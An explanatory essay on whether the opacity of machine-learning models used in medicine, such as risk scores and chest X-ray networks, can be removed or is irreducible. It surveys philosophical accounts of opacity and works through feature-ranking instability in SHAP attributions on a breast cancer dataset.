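# Contingent and irreducible opacity in machine-learning models used for medical decisions

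## What it means for a medical model to be opaque

Hospitals use machine-learning models to flag suspicious scans and estimate which patients are likely to get worse. Each model is a mathematical rule that a computer fitted to past patients' records, rather than one that experts wrote. Doctors who rely on a model often cannot find out why it gave a particular answer for a patient, and sometimes its builders cannot either. A model is opaque to a person who cannot know why it produces its outputs. Many writers call an opaque model a "black box".

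Some opacity can be removed, for example if a company publishes what it keeps secret or a designer chooses a simpler model. Other opacity may be impossible to remove, because the model's answer depends on more interacting and correlated quantities than anyone could keep in mind. Where the line between the two falls is disputed, and it matters a good deal for doctors deciding whether to use a tool and for patients whom a tool has harmed.

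### How training sets a model's parameters

Most medical models come from supervised training. The developers collect examples that already have answers, such as 100,000 chest X-rays, each labeled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" by a radiologist. They also choose a formula that turns the inputs, or features, into a prediction. The formula contains adjustable numbers called parameters. Logistic regression is one of the simplest formulas in medical use. The computer multiplies each feature by a parameter called a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a total z, and converts z into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

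The parameters usually start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are useless. For each example, the computer compares the prediction with the label and calculates a penalty called the loss. When the patient has pneumonia, the standard loss is −ln(p), where p is the predicted probability of pneumonia. A prediction of 0.20 gives a loss of 1.61, and a prediction of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39. The computer uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter would lower the loss. It adjusts all the parameters slightly, moves to the next batch of examples and repeats this many thousands of times. The developers then test the model on patients who were not in the training data.

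Training adjusts a model's parameters only to make its predictions match the labels. Nobody picks the final values or needs to know what any of them stands for. If the labels measure something other than the disease, the parameters will fit that instead.

A neural network chains many such formulas together in layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of numbers from the layer before, applies a simple rule (often replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result on. Training works the same way but adjusts far more parameters.

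### A risk score and an X-ray network compared

Doctors use a score called CURB-65 to judge how dangerous a case of pneumonia is. It gives one point for each of five features: new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/L, a breathing rate of 30 or more per minute, low blood pressure, and an age of 65 or over. An invented patient, a man of 72 with a fever and a cough, is alert, has a urea of 9.1 mmol/L, takes 24 breaths a minute and has a blood pressure of 118/70. He gets one point for urea and one for age, so his score is 2. The College of Family Physicians of Canada's reference card, *CURB-65 Pneumonia Predictive Tool* (2012), lists a 9.2% chance of death within 30 days and treatment on an ordinary ward for a score of 2. It lists 1.5% and treatment at home for scores of 0 or 1, and 22% and intensive care for scores of 3 or more.

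His doctor can fully explain this to him. Age and urea raised his score, and with a urea of 6.5 he would have scored 1 and might have gone home. She can also question the score. If he has long-standing kidney disease, his urea may be high for reasons unrelated to his lungs, and she may decide to discount that point. She can even look up why the score was designed as it was. Its developers, who studied 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands, found that low blood albumin also predicted death, but left it out because many hospitals could not routinely measure it at admission.

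Now suppose a neural network processes the same man's chest X-ray and returns a 0.83 probability of pneumonia. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 50,176 brightness values. In a typical design, the first layer slides small grids of weights across the image. At each position, a three-by-three grid multiplies nine neighbouring values by nine weights and adds the products. The doctor could check one of these sums by hand. She might even notice that a certain grid gives a large total wherever dark meets light, and so works as an edge detector.

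Her account holds up to this point. The next layer combines edges, the one after combines those combinations, and several layers later each number depends on a wide patch of the film and on thousands of earlier weights. The numbers are still exact, but they no longer correspond to features we can name. A single unit might give a high value for fluid in the lung, for ribs at a certain angle and for the lettering that a technician placed in the corner. The last layer adds up perhaps a thousand such values to get z = 1.59, then converts it to 0.83.

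So the explanation stops at the step from edges to intermediate quantities that have no clinical meaning. A computer can print every line of the arithmetic, but Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) argue in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that human short-term memory cannot take in the millions of weighted parameters that diagnostic models often contain. The doctor cannot say which finding decided the answer or what would have changed it. She cannot even be sure that the answer concerns the lungs, because an output of 0.83 would look the same if it reflected something else. *Stop comparing spells* (2026) describes a case in which networks trained to detect pneumonia were instead detecting which hospital had taken the X-ray.

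This matters because others expect her to be able to explain her diagnosis. *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* describes the norm that a professional who gives a diagnosis should be able to trace the steps that led to it, or at least reconstruct them afterwards. Hatherley and colleagues object that experts' explanations often fail to match the process behind their judgments, and that people rely on them regardless. Similarly, a radiologist who points to a white patch in the right lung is not reporting how her own visual system works. The objection has some force, but a colleague can look at the same patch and disagree about it, which nobody can do with an unnamed unit in a middle layer.

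### Where opacity comes from

In 2016 Jenna Burrell separated three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse. The first is concealment, where a company or government agency keeps the workings of its system secret. The second is a lack of technical knowledge, which leaves a person unable to read the code and equations. The third is a mismatch between how machine learning works, by optimising over a very large number of dimensions at once, and how people reason. Even an expert with full access to the system would still face this mismatch.

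Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence*, apply the same scheme to medicine. In their view, better regulation can reduce concealment and education can reduce ignorance, but the mismatch is inherent in machine learning.

Burrell's scheme sorts opacity by its source, but it does not settle whether anyone could remove it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out that whoever builds a decision system also chooses the algorithm, and with it the amount of technical opacity. They add that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse. How often this holds in medicine is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between a mortality score and a model that reads X-rays. But the mismatch between a model's mathematics and human reasoning is a property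 of a particular model, which somebody decided to use.

### Opaque to whom, and about what

A model can be clear to one person and opaque to another, and the people involved with a medical model usually lack different information. The developer of the X-ray network has its training data and all its parameters but does not know what most of its units respond to. The doctor knows the patient but has neither the data nor the parameters. An intensive-care clinician quoted in *Before the Clinic* (2025) "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". These are easy to provide for CURB-65, but the network has millions of weights, and seeing them would not help the clinician understand it.

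Patients need a different kind of explanation, and may not even know that a model was involved. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) warns that explanations designed for the clinician who operates the system can exclude the patient affected by the decision. Clinicians also vary, from a senior cardiologist to an overworked junior doctor with no time to study a chart of weights. In sub-Saharan Africa, where more patients now use AI health tools directly on their phones, no clinician may be involved. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026) therefore asks for a plain account, in the local language, of what the system found and why. An explanation of a single patient's case is less useful to regulators. According to *From Explainability to Action* (2025), a study of mental health screening, they need explanations that let them audit a system and check whether it complies with the law.

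Whether a model is opaque also depends on what one wants to explain. Hatherley and colleagues borrow the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between training opacity (experts cannot say how the data led to the model's parameters) and inference opacity (experts cannot say why a given input leads to a given output). Goisauf and Cano Abadía (2022), in their review *Ethics of AI in Radiology*, report a further term, "explanatory opacity", for patterns whose link to a disease current medical knowledge cannot explain. A doctor might know exactly which texture in a scan drives a prediction without knowing why that texture matters. She would need medical research to find out, because examining the model further would not help.

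The more a model does, the more people seem to want to know about it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) presented a series of scenarios to a panel of 31 people, including 11 health professionals, 4 software developers and 4 patient partners. The minimum transparency the panel required before adopting a tool rose steadily from tools that inform patients, to tools that inform clinicians or sort patients by urgency, to tools that diagnose, and finally to tools that treat. However, the panel saw the greatest risk in tools that sort patients. The panel was small, but the ordering of transparency requirements is plausible because people want more explanation when the consequences for the patient are greater.

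### Contingent and irreducible opacity

Opacity is contingent if disclosure, better tools, a different design or more investment would remove it, and irreducible if it would remain after all such efforts, at least for human beings.

A widely used American risk algorithm is a clear example of contingent opacity. Its users took its output as a measure of how ill patients were, but *Stop comparing spells* recounts that its developers had trained it to predict health care costs as a stand-in for need. Less money is spent on the care of Black patients, so the algorithm underestimated how sick they were. Users could have learned what they were missing from one sentence about what the model predicted, without having to understand its mathematics.

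Examples of irreducible opacity are less certain. A good candidate is a neural network from the AI company DeepMind that predicts when a patient's kidneys are about to fail. Older warning systems track creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, and doctors know why it matters. DeepMind's model may use creatinine too, but it draws on regularities across a vast number of variables. *Can Robots Do Epidemiology?* argues that a person who could see all the parameters of such a model still could not infer the rule that turns its inputs into its outputs. Many of the inputs also move together, which statisticians call collinearity. Creatinine and urea, for example, both tend to rise when kidneys fail, and there may be no single right answer about which of them a prediction rests on.

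The argument about parameters shows only that disclosing them would not make the model understandable. To call the opacity irreducible, one must also show that better tools could not remove it and that no simpler design would predict as well. Philosophers disagree about what is needed to show that an obstacle is essential.

The distinction matters in practice because someone can be asked to remove contingent opacity. A regulator can order a company to disclose information about its model, and a hospital can refuse to buy the model until the company does. Cofone and Strandburg stress that disclosure need not be all or nothing, since different audiences can receive different information. Even when nobody can follow a system's internal computation, developers can disclose its objectives and training data, which is the information users of the cost algorithm needed.

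When a model's opacity is irreducible, no one can explain its decisions. Hospitals and regulators can only manage the opacity, for example by testing the model on their own patients, watching its errors and restricting what it may decide. Confusing irreducible opacity with contingent opacity causes problems either way. A company that passes off a design choice as a mathematical necessity avoids a fair demand for an explanation. A regulator who insists on an explanation that nobody can give is likely to receive one that is plausible but unfounded.

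### Interpretability, explanation and faithfulness

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) compares three responses to opacity in medicine. One, reliabilism, is based on a model's record of reliable results. The other two are meant to provide the missing understanding.

An interpretable model is designed so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. CURB-65 is an example, and so is a short decision tree, which leads from one yes-or-no question to the next. Interpretability comes in degrees. For example, a logistic regression with five features is much easier to follow than one with five thousand.

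A post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for a trained model's output after the model has produced it. Many are feature attributions, which score how much each input contributed. If a model puts a patient's risk at 30% and the average is 9%, SHAP, the best-known method, might credit 12 of the extra 21 percentage points to urea and 9 to age. For images, a saliency map highlights the regions that most affected the output.

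Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. If a saliency map highlights the lower right lung when the output really depends on the lettering in the corner of the image, the explanation is unfaithful, and it is more dangerous because it looks sensible. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, argues that no post-hoc explanation can be completely faithful, because one that was would equal the model and make the original unnecessary. Hatherley and colleagues reply that an approximation can still help a doctor predict how a model will behave. Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not guarantee good medicine, since it may reveal that the output was based on a bad reason.

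### Medical models in use in 2026

By September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, according to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Radiology accounted for 78% of the devices cleared up to December 2025 (TechTarget, *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits*, 2026), so the X-ray network above is closer to the typical product than the five-point score is. However, *From Explainability to Action* notes that simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees remain in active use as transparent baselines against which developers must justify anything more complex.

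The newest medical models are language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that generate text or other content. Two such products, Cognita Chest X-Ray and Aidoc's First Read, draft preliminary reports on chest X-rays for a radiologist to review. Both received the agency's Breakthrough designation in 2026, which helps speed development and review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the designation is not permission to sell.

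Many generative AI-enabled medical devices are built on a general-purpose model from another company, so even the device's manufacturer may not know much about the model. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports the FDA's concern that limited information about the model's training data and architecture makes it hard to trace an error to the device itself. This part of the opacity is contingent, since the supplier could disclose more. A language model can also give reasons for its findings in fluent medical prose, but the same network generates both the reasons and the findings, and fluency is not evidence that the reasons reflect how the model reached its findings.

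## When opacity counts as removable and when as irreducible

Checking whether anyone can explain a model today is easy, but claiming that nobody ever will requires an argument. Philosophers have offered several, and they disagree about what causes opacity and whose ignorance makes a model opaque. Two writers who both call a medical model irreducibly opaque may therefore be making quite different claims.

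### A definition from computer simulation

Much of the debate starts from work on computer simulations, programs that calculate step by step how a system such as the atmosphere changes. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, defines a process as epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if that person does not know all of its "epistemically relevant" elements at that time. These are roughly the elements that bear on whether to believe the result. The process is essentially opaque if a knower of that kind could never know them all.

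Whether a process counts as opaque depends largely on what is "relevant", which Humphreys leaves open. Mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is part of the justification or too trivial to mention. Similarly, a doctor who works out a CURB-65 score gets the urea value from a laboratory analyser whose chemistry she probably cannot describe. The score is opaque to her only if that chemistry counts as relevant.

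Humphreys says that in most simulations the computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. But he grants that the opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an analytic solution, meaning a formula that gives the result directly. New mathematics could therefore remove even essential opacity, without any change in human nature.

People could check every step of a model's calculation and still not understand its answer. Suppose the X-ray network that gave a 0.83 probability of pneumonia performs a billion multiplications for each film. A person doing one every ten seconds, day and night, would need about 317 years to check a single answer. A thousand people could finish in under four months, but they would then have all the numbers without knowing why the answer was 0.83. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes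 the same problem using a glass of water. A computer that followed every molecule would produce "a mountain of computer tape", and nobody would know how to find the temperature or the turbulence in it.

### Which property of a network makes it opaque

Neural networks have several features that people blame for opacity. Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, examines five of them:

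- Networks are very large.
- They calculate with continuous values.
- They are nonlinear, so their output need not change in proportion to their input.
- Their internal quantities have no fixed meaning.
- They learn from small batches of examples, and the order of the batches affects the result.

He tests each feature by adding it to a model that everyone finds transparent, such as a small decision tree, and asking whether the model becomes opaque. He does this separately for inference opacity (not knowing why an input leads to an output) and training opacity (not knowing how the data led to the parameters).

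Only size is enough to make a model inference-opaque. No one could follow a decision tree with a million nested if-then rules, although each rule is simple. Nonlinearity is not enough, because small decision trees are nonlinear and people follow them easily. CURB-65 is also nonlinear and easy to follow, since a rise in urea from 6.0 to 6.9 changes nothing and a rise from 6.9 to 7.1 adds a point. Combining inputs into new quantities is not enough either, because doctors merge height and weight into a body mass index without losing track of either. Søgaard proposes as a "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque, though he says he has no proof that size is the only cause.

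For training opacity, the cause is learning in batches. Even a network with two parameters is training-opaque if nobody kept a record of the order in which it processed its examples. (A few batch-by-batch methods escape this, because they always reach the same result whatever the order.)

Søgaard also argues that inference opacity does not depend on training. Developers usually give a network random starting values. By a very unlikely chance, those values could equal the final parameters of another network that had been trained. The two networks would then be identical and equally hard to explain, although one had no training history. So a doctor who wants to know why a film scored 0.83 does not need to know how training went, but a lawyer does need to know this to find out how the network came to rely on a particular hospital's markings.

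Søgaard calls a network inference-opaque if experts cannot say "upon inspection" why it gives its outputs. A large network may well meet this definition, but better tools might still explain what inspection cannot. Søgaard himself wants researchers to build smaller models that approximate large ones, though he does not think this will be easy. Researchers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million would still have 50,000.

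According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026), the philosopher Florian Boge draws a different distinction, between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. A developer might understand the training procedure well and still not know which pattern in the X-rays the network has picked up. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, notes that solving one problem need not solve the other. People may be able to interpret the predictions of a model whose internal workings are obscure, and information about a model's workings may not reveal what the model represents. Boge's distinction does not settle whether either kind of opacity can be removed.

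### Why a full record of training may not be enough

Søgaard holds that a complete training history would make training accessible. For a network with n parameters and m batches, he estimates that one would have to summarise at least m × n² interactions, or 10^18 with a million of each. But he sees the obstacle as a missing record, and developers could in principle keep one.

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, think that the designers of a network can fail to understand its training even though they have the learning algorithm, the data and the settings, and can watch every parameter change. The results of training still surprise them. For example, some networks fit their training data perfectly, noise included, and still do well on new cases, which the orthodox view of learning did not predict. Stein and Raidl call this lack of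 understanding "learning opacity" and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems.

One is sensitivity to the starting point, which Stein and Raidl illustrate with a simple rule from population biology that turns each value x into 4x(1 − x). If you start at 0.51, the tenth result is about 0.53. If you start at 0.52, it is about 0.996. Networks also depend on their starting weights. In one experiment they cite, a network learned with one method of drawing those weights but failed to learn with another that differed in a single setting. This is weaker evidence than the population example, because changing that setting alters all the starting weights. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that it is debatable whether this is a small change.

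Another property is feedback. In the simplest case, each training step changes a weight w according to the rule

new w = old w − ε × g

where ε is a fixed step size and g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. The slope depends on the current values of all the other weights, and each of those is changing too. Researchers have struggled to find a usable formula for how the weights of a realistic network develop, so they run experiments and generalise from the results, with all the usual risks of bad statistics.

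Training is also sensitive to small changes in the data. Stein and Raidl describe a study in which a change to one training image, too slight for a person to see, flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images, which nobody could have foreseen by looking at the altered image.

They conclude that learning opacity does not come from restricted access or the limits of human cognition, and that some of its sources "may be irreducible". They argue that these sources are fundamental to how networks learn, so removing them would produce a different kind of learning.

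The argument does not quite establish that conclusion. Much of the evidence concerns prediction, and people can often explain what they could not predict. A cardiologist cannot predict which patient's blood clot will break loose, but she can explain the stroke afterwards. Opacity also counts as contingent if a different design could remove it, and Stein and Raidl do not extend their pessimism to algorithms that are interpretable from the outset. They also suggest that researchers may come to understand training by studying it at a coarser scale than single weights.

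### Opacity by accident, by nature and by future discovery

Other writers sort opacity by what people can do about it. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, call opacity accidental when it comes from avoidable conditions such as secrecy, missing documentation or a badly designed interface. They describe a welfare agency whose algorithm rejects applicants without giving reasons. The agency fixes this by stating specific reasons, citing the rules and offering an appeal. The algorithm stays just as complex, but applicants can now contest its decisions.

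Per se opacity, in contrast, comes from the model's complexity. Herrera and Calderón's example is a deep learning model that helps radiologists find lung abnormalities on chest X-rays. Even its developers cannot interpret its internal logic. Engineers use indirect tools to check whether its behaviour drifts over time, and patients get a general explanation in plain language. Herrera and Calderón say institutions should manage this kind of opacity because they cannot eliminate it.

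Herrera and Calderón's radiology example is realistic, but they stipulate that nobody can interpret the model, without showing that better tools would fail or that a more interpretable design would miss more abnormalities. They also link accidental opacity to Boge's opacity of training. This is a poor fit because, if Stein and Raidl are right, how a network learns can remain puzzling even when the documentation is perfect.

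Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three types of opacity. Under shallow opacity, the person affected does not know how a system reached its output, but the institution that runs it could find out. Under standard opacity, the experts do not know either. Deep opacity concerns what a body of data might reveal in the future, once people analyse it with new methods or combine it with other data. The name does not refer to deep neural networks.

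Müller mentions the monitoring of premature babies in intensive care. Hospitals used to discard almost all of the data from these monitors. When researchers analysed it, they found patterns that gave warning of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Neither the hospital nor a parent who had agreed to the monitoring earlier could have known that the data contained this information. This would be true even if every model in the hospital were as simple as CURB-65. Deep opacity is a serious problem for consent and privacy, but it does not explain why a doctor cannot account for a score of 0.83.

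### Three meanings of "irreducible"

Calling a model's opacity irreducible can mean that no possible being could explain the model, that no human could, or that nobody could with an acceptable amount of resources. These claims each need different evidence.

None of these writers shows that a trained model would be opaque to every possible knower. Søgaard comes close to ruling this out. He points out that everything a network computes on the way to a prediction is explicit and could be printed, and that the only problem is that there is too much of it for us to take in. He even thinks that networks are less opaque than doctors, because nobody can print a doctor's reasoning or recover all the past patients who shaped it. Humphreys ties essential opacity to the nature of the knower, so a process that is opaque to us need not be opaque to a being with a better memory. Müller says that deep opacity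 would remain even with perfect expert knowledge, but he means knowledge of present methods, and his question is about data. Stein and Raidl deny that cognitive limits are to blame, which points towards the strongest claim, but their evidence is about what human researchers fail to anticipate.

The claim that no human could explain a model has more support. Humphreys says this of simulations, and Herrera and Calderón say it of deep learning when they attribute per se opacity to the limits of human interpretation.

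The best argument that some opacity is irreducible comes from Søgaard, who observes that some problems have no short solution. Suppose a program judges whether a film review is favourable. For a brief review, we can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, more words matter, until nobody can keep them all in mind. A medical prediction might work the same way. If a patient's prognosis really depends on several hundred weak signs, any list short enough to read will leave out most of what determines it. However, we cannot tell whether a disease is like this from the number of parameters in a model. A large network may be computing something fairly simple, and Søgaard notes that much smaller models can often reproduce what very large ones do.

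The most modest claim is about the resources needed to remove opacity. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, reads Humphreys as saying that what is impossible for a person depends on limited time, money and computing power, so more efficient tools make fewer things impossible. Greif similarly counts opacity as essential only to the extent that people have no realistic way to overcome their constraints. Even Müller does not call avoiding standard and deep opacity impossible, though he says it would take massive changes in data science, including giving up identifiable data.

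A claim that a model costs too much to understand can go out of date, and it depends on who is paying. A single hospital could not afford to spend a year studying one X-ray network, but a manufacturer that sells the network to hundreds of hospitals might be able to, and a regulator could reasonably ask it to try. If the manufacturer replies that the model is inherently opaque, it is claiming that people are unable to understand the model, when the question is whether its budget can cover the study.

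### Explaining a model at another level

Zednik's main objection is that opacity should not be measured by whether someone understands the parameters. For him, a relevant element is anything a person can cite to explain an output, and different people need to cite different things. He borrows a scheme from David Marr, who studied human and animal vision and held that one can explain the same system at several levels, by asking what it does, why that is appropriate in its environment, how it does it, and where in the hardware it happens.

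Zednik applies this to a bank's loan-scoring system. The clerk who enters the data needs to know what goes in and what comes out. The official who decides on the loan needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. An auditor needs to know whether the system penalises people born abroad. Only the engineers need to know how it calculates the score. For several of these people, an explanation of the system has to refer to the world it was trained on. His example is a story, probably apocryphal, about a network that seemed to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones but had learned to tell cloudy photographs from sunny ones. An observer who noticed the clouds would know what was wrong without understanding the network's weights.

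The pneumonia networks that detected which hospital had taken the X-ray are a medical example of this. A radiologist can learn about the hospital effect, the most important thing to know about these networks, in words she already uses.

Greif observes that scientists routinely accept opacity in parts of a model that they consider irrelevant to their question. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* discusses the philosopher Emily Sullivan's claim that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model that is neither simple nor transparent. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on opaque methods when other methods provide independent checks. Such checks give people a reason to trust an output, but they don't explain it.

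There are two main replies, and neither amounts to a refutation. The first is that a higher-level explanation is a summary, and summaries leave things out. Søgaard treats the search for a good one as a calculation. Researchers look for the smaller model that minimises

disagreement with the original + λ × size of the smaller model

where λ sets how much they value brevity. If λ is high, they get a short explanation that may often be wrong about the original. If it is low, they get an accurate one that nobody can read. Whether there is a usable compromise is something to find out for each model. Søgaard cites research suggesting that saliency maps, which are very short summaries, are unreliable.

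The second reply is that a suitable higher level may not exist. Stein and Raidl use predators and prey to show that a system can be intractable in detail but manageable as a whole. Ecologists cannot calculate the fate of every fox and rabbit, but two equations describe how the populations rise and fall together. The equations work because population size is a meaningful quantity that follows its own rules. The middle layers of an X-ray network may contain no comparable quantity. Zednik similarly concedes that a heat map explains an image classifier only if the highlighted area looks like something people recognise. Machine learning is good at finding patterns that nobody recognises, and he allows that some systems may stay opaque whatever techniques people apply.

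Zednik is right that people can answer many of their questions about a model even when it is opaque at the level of its parameters. His argument is weaker for the question doctors ask most often, which is why the model gave a particular answer for a particular patient. Knowing that a network tends to respond to fluid in the lungs does not show that it did so in that patient's case.

### A test for medical models

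The question "is this model opaque?" is therefore too vague to answer unless we specify who needs to know something, what they need to know, and what would have to change for them to know it. The answer can differ for the same X-ray network depending on these details.

| Who needs to know | What they need to know | What would have to change | Kind of opacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital buying a risk score | What quantity the score predicts | The company publishes it | Contingent |
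| A radiologist | Whether the X-ray network relies on hospital markings | Someone tests it on films with the markings removed or swapped | Contingent |
| The same radiologist | Why this patient's film scored 0.83 | Someone finds a short, faithful account, or a simpler model that predicts as well | Undecided |
| The developer | Why training led to these parameters and not others | Researchers find a theory that predicts the result of training | Undecided |
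| A patient who donates scans | Everything the scans might ever reveal | The patient learns the results of future methods in advance | Irreducible |

Opacity is contingent if someone can name a specific change that would remove it and a person able to make that change. The remaining question is who should bear the burden of making it. If the change would make the model less accurate, that loss is part of the burden.

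If nobody can name a change that would remove the opacity, it is undecided whether the opacity is removable or irreducible. Calling it irreducible requires a positive reason to think that every remedy would fail. That reason might be a mathematical proof or good evidence that the output depends on more signs than any person could follow. Failed attempts are some evidence, but only if people have tried seriously. A manufacturer that calls its X-ray network unexplainable should be able to say which question about the network cannot be answered and which remedies it has tested.

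## What mathematical proofs say about the limits of explanation

A mathematical proof would be the best reason to call a model's opacity irreducible, since no future tool can get around a theorem. Several recent papers contain proofs that each rule out one precisely defined kind of explanation. How much a proof matters for medicine depends on whether doctors and patients need the kind it rules out.

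### Many equally good models

Training data rarely single out one best model. Suppose two measurements of a tumour, a and b, have the same spread and correlate at 0.98. One model scores risk as 3a + b and another as a + 3b, so the first relies mostly on a and the second mostly on b. Because a and b nearly always rise and fall together, the two models' scores correlate at 0.995, and it could take a very large number of patients to show which model is better. If a and b were uncorrelated, the scores would correlate at only 0.6, and far fewer patients would be enough.

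Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Collinearity makes it much stronger. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, give the size of the effect for a linear model fitted to n patients. The variance of the estimated difference between two weights is at least

2σ² / (n(1 − ρ))

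where σ² is the random noise in the outcome and ρ is the correlation between the two features. At a correlation of 0.98, this is 50 times what it would be for uncorrelated features. A researcher would need 50 times as many patients to measure the difference equally well.

More data would not help if the two features were interchangeable. Swapping the inputs a and b in any model that relies more on a gives a model that relies more on b. The new model predicts just as well, because the population looks the same after the swap. Caraker and colleagues conclude that a training method with no built-in preference will produce each kind of model half the time. Real measurements are seldom exactly interchangeable, so in practice one kind of model will be somewhat more common than the other.

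### Why no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete

Developers often summarise a model by ranking its features from most to least important. They usually start from a score for each feature, such as the average size of its SHAP values across many patients. Caraker and colleagues define three properties that one might want from the ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever that model gives the first a higher score.
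- It is stable if it stays the same whichever of the equally good models one looks at.
- It is complete if it decides every pair of features and leaves no ties.

A mathematical proof shows that no ranking of features can be complete, stable and faithful when equally good models disagree about the order of two features. Suppose one model scores a tumour's perimeter above its area, and another scores area above perimeter. A complete ranking has to put one of them first. If it puts perimeter first, a stable ranking must do the same for the second model, but a ranking faithful to that model must put area first. If it puts area first, the same contradiction arises with the first model.

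Caraker and colleagues also checked this argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The argument applies to any method of scoring features, not just SHAP, provided that the method can rank features in opposite orders for two good models.

"Faithful" here means only that the ranking agrees with the scores, whether or not the scores match what the model computes. The theorem would hold even if SHAP described every model perfectly, so a better attribution method would not solve the problem.

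### The breast cancer example

Caraker and colleagues tested this on a well-known Wisconsin dataset of 569 samples from breast lumps. Each sample has 30 features that describe the cell nuclei in an image. They include the mean radius, perimeter and area of the nuclei, and the "worst" values, which come from the largest nuclei in the sample. Several features therefore measure size in different ways.

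They trained 50 models with XGBoost, a popular program that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The models had the same settings but different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. They then calculated SHAP scores for each model and counted how often pairs of features switched order.

| Pair of features | Correlation | How often the order swapped |
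|---|---|---|
| Worst perimeter and worst area | 0.98 | 48% |
| Mean concavity and mean concave points | 0.96 | 42% |
| Worst radius and worst perimeter | 0.99 | 36% |
| Mean radius and mean perimeter | 0.99 | 28% |
| Mean area and mean concave points | 0.82 | 2% |

A coin toss would give 50%, so the order of worst perimeter and worst area by importance is close to random. If a study trained one model and reported that perimeter matters more than area, that result would depend mostly on the random seed.

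The order becomes unstable only when two features are both highly correlated and similarly important. In the last row, mean area and mean concave points are quite closely correlated, but one contributes clearly more to the predictions, and nearly every model ranks the same one higher. Differences in importance also explain why the pairs correlated at 0.99 swap less often than the pair at 0.98.

XGBoost's design helps explain the swaps. If the first tree happens to use perimeter, it takes most of the information that perimeter and area share, so later trees gain little by using area. In an idealised version of this process, the first feature used scores 1/(1 − ρ²) times as high as the other, where ρ is the correlation between them. By this formula, trees trained on artificial data with a correlation of 0.95 should use the leading feature about ten times as often as the others, but Caraker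 and colleagues observed ratios between 1.3 and 2.6, depending on tree depth. Random forests, which train their trees independently, should use correlated features almost equally. The imbalance therefore depends partly on a design choice, although some feature must still score slightly higher.

Some of the swaps behind the 48% figure may come from scoring the models on different patients, because each retraining also divided the patients differently into training and test groups. Across all 435 pairs of features, 37% swapped in more than a tenth of cases. When the researchers kept the same training and test patients and varied only the seed, that share fell to 23%. With all random sampling switched off, XGBoost produced 50 identical models and no swaps. But a hospital that retrains its model every year on new patients will still have this problem, since a change in the data can have the same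 effect as a change of seed.

How common this is in medicine is less clear. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found at least one unstable pair in 68% of them. The rate was similar for "healthcare-related" data, at six out of nine datasets. However, one of those nine concerns the biodegradation of chemicals and another concerns software defects, so the medical sample is very small.

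### Averaging over models, and what it costs

Caraker and colleagues' proposed remedy is to give up completeness. The developer trains many models with different seeds, averages each feature's score across them, and ranks the features by their averages. If two features are interchangeable, their averages should be nearly equal, and the developer reports a tie.

Averages are almost never exactly equal, so someone must decide when a gap is small enough to count as a tie. Caraker and colleagues use a standard statistical test and call the order unreliable if the gap is less than 1.96 standard errors. For worst perimeter and worst area, the average gap is about 0.15 times the standard deviation of the gap across models. With 25 models, this is 0.15 × √25 = 0.75 standard errors, well below the threshold. A developer who followed this rule would report the two features as tied.

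If the developer ranks the two features anyway, averaging across models stabilizes their order slowly. The features swapped places 44.8% of the time with single models, 45.2% with averages of 10, and 29.8% with averages of 25. Caraker and colleagues recommend at least 25 models, which brought swaps below 4% in their tests on artificial data, but 25 is not enough for the hardest pair in a real medical dataset.

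The paper also reports that swaps fell to zero with averages of 50 models. This figure probably means very little, because there were only 50 trained models. If each set was drawn without repeats, only one set of 50 was possible, so every average was identical and no swap could occur. The zero is also doubtful under the paper's own formula, which requires 2.71/0.15² models, or about 120, to keep the chance of a wrong order to 5%. With 50 models, the same reasoning gives a wrong order about 14% of the time.

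Training 25 models instead of one uses 25 times as much computing. This takes minutes for a small table of measurements but could be a serious expense for a large image network.

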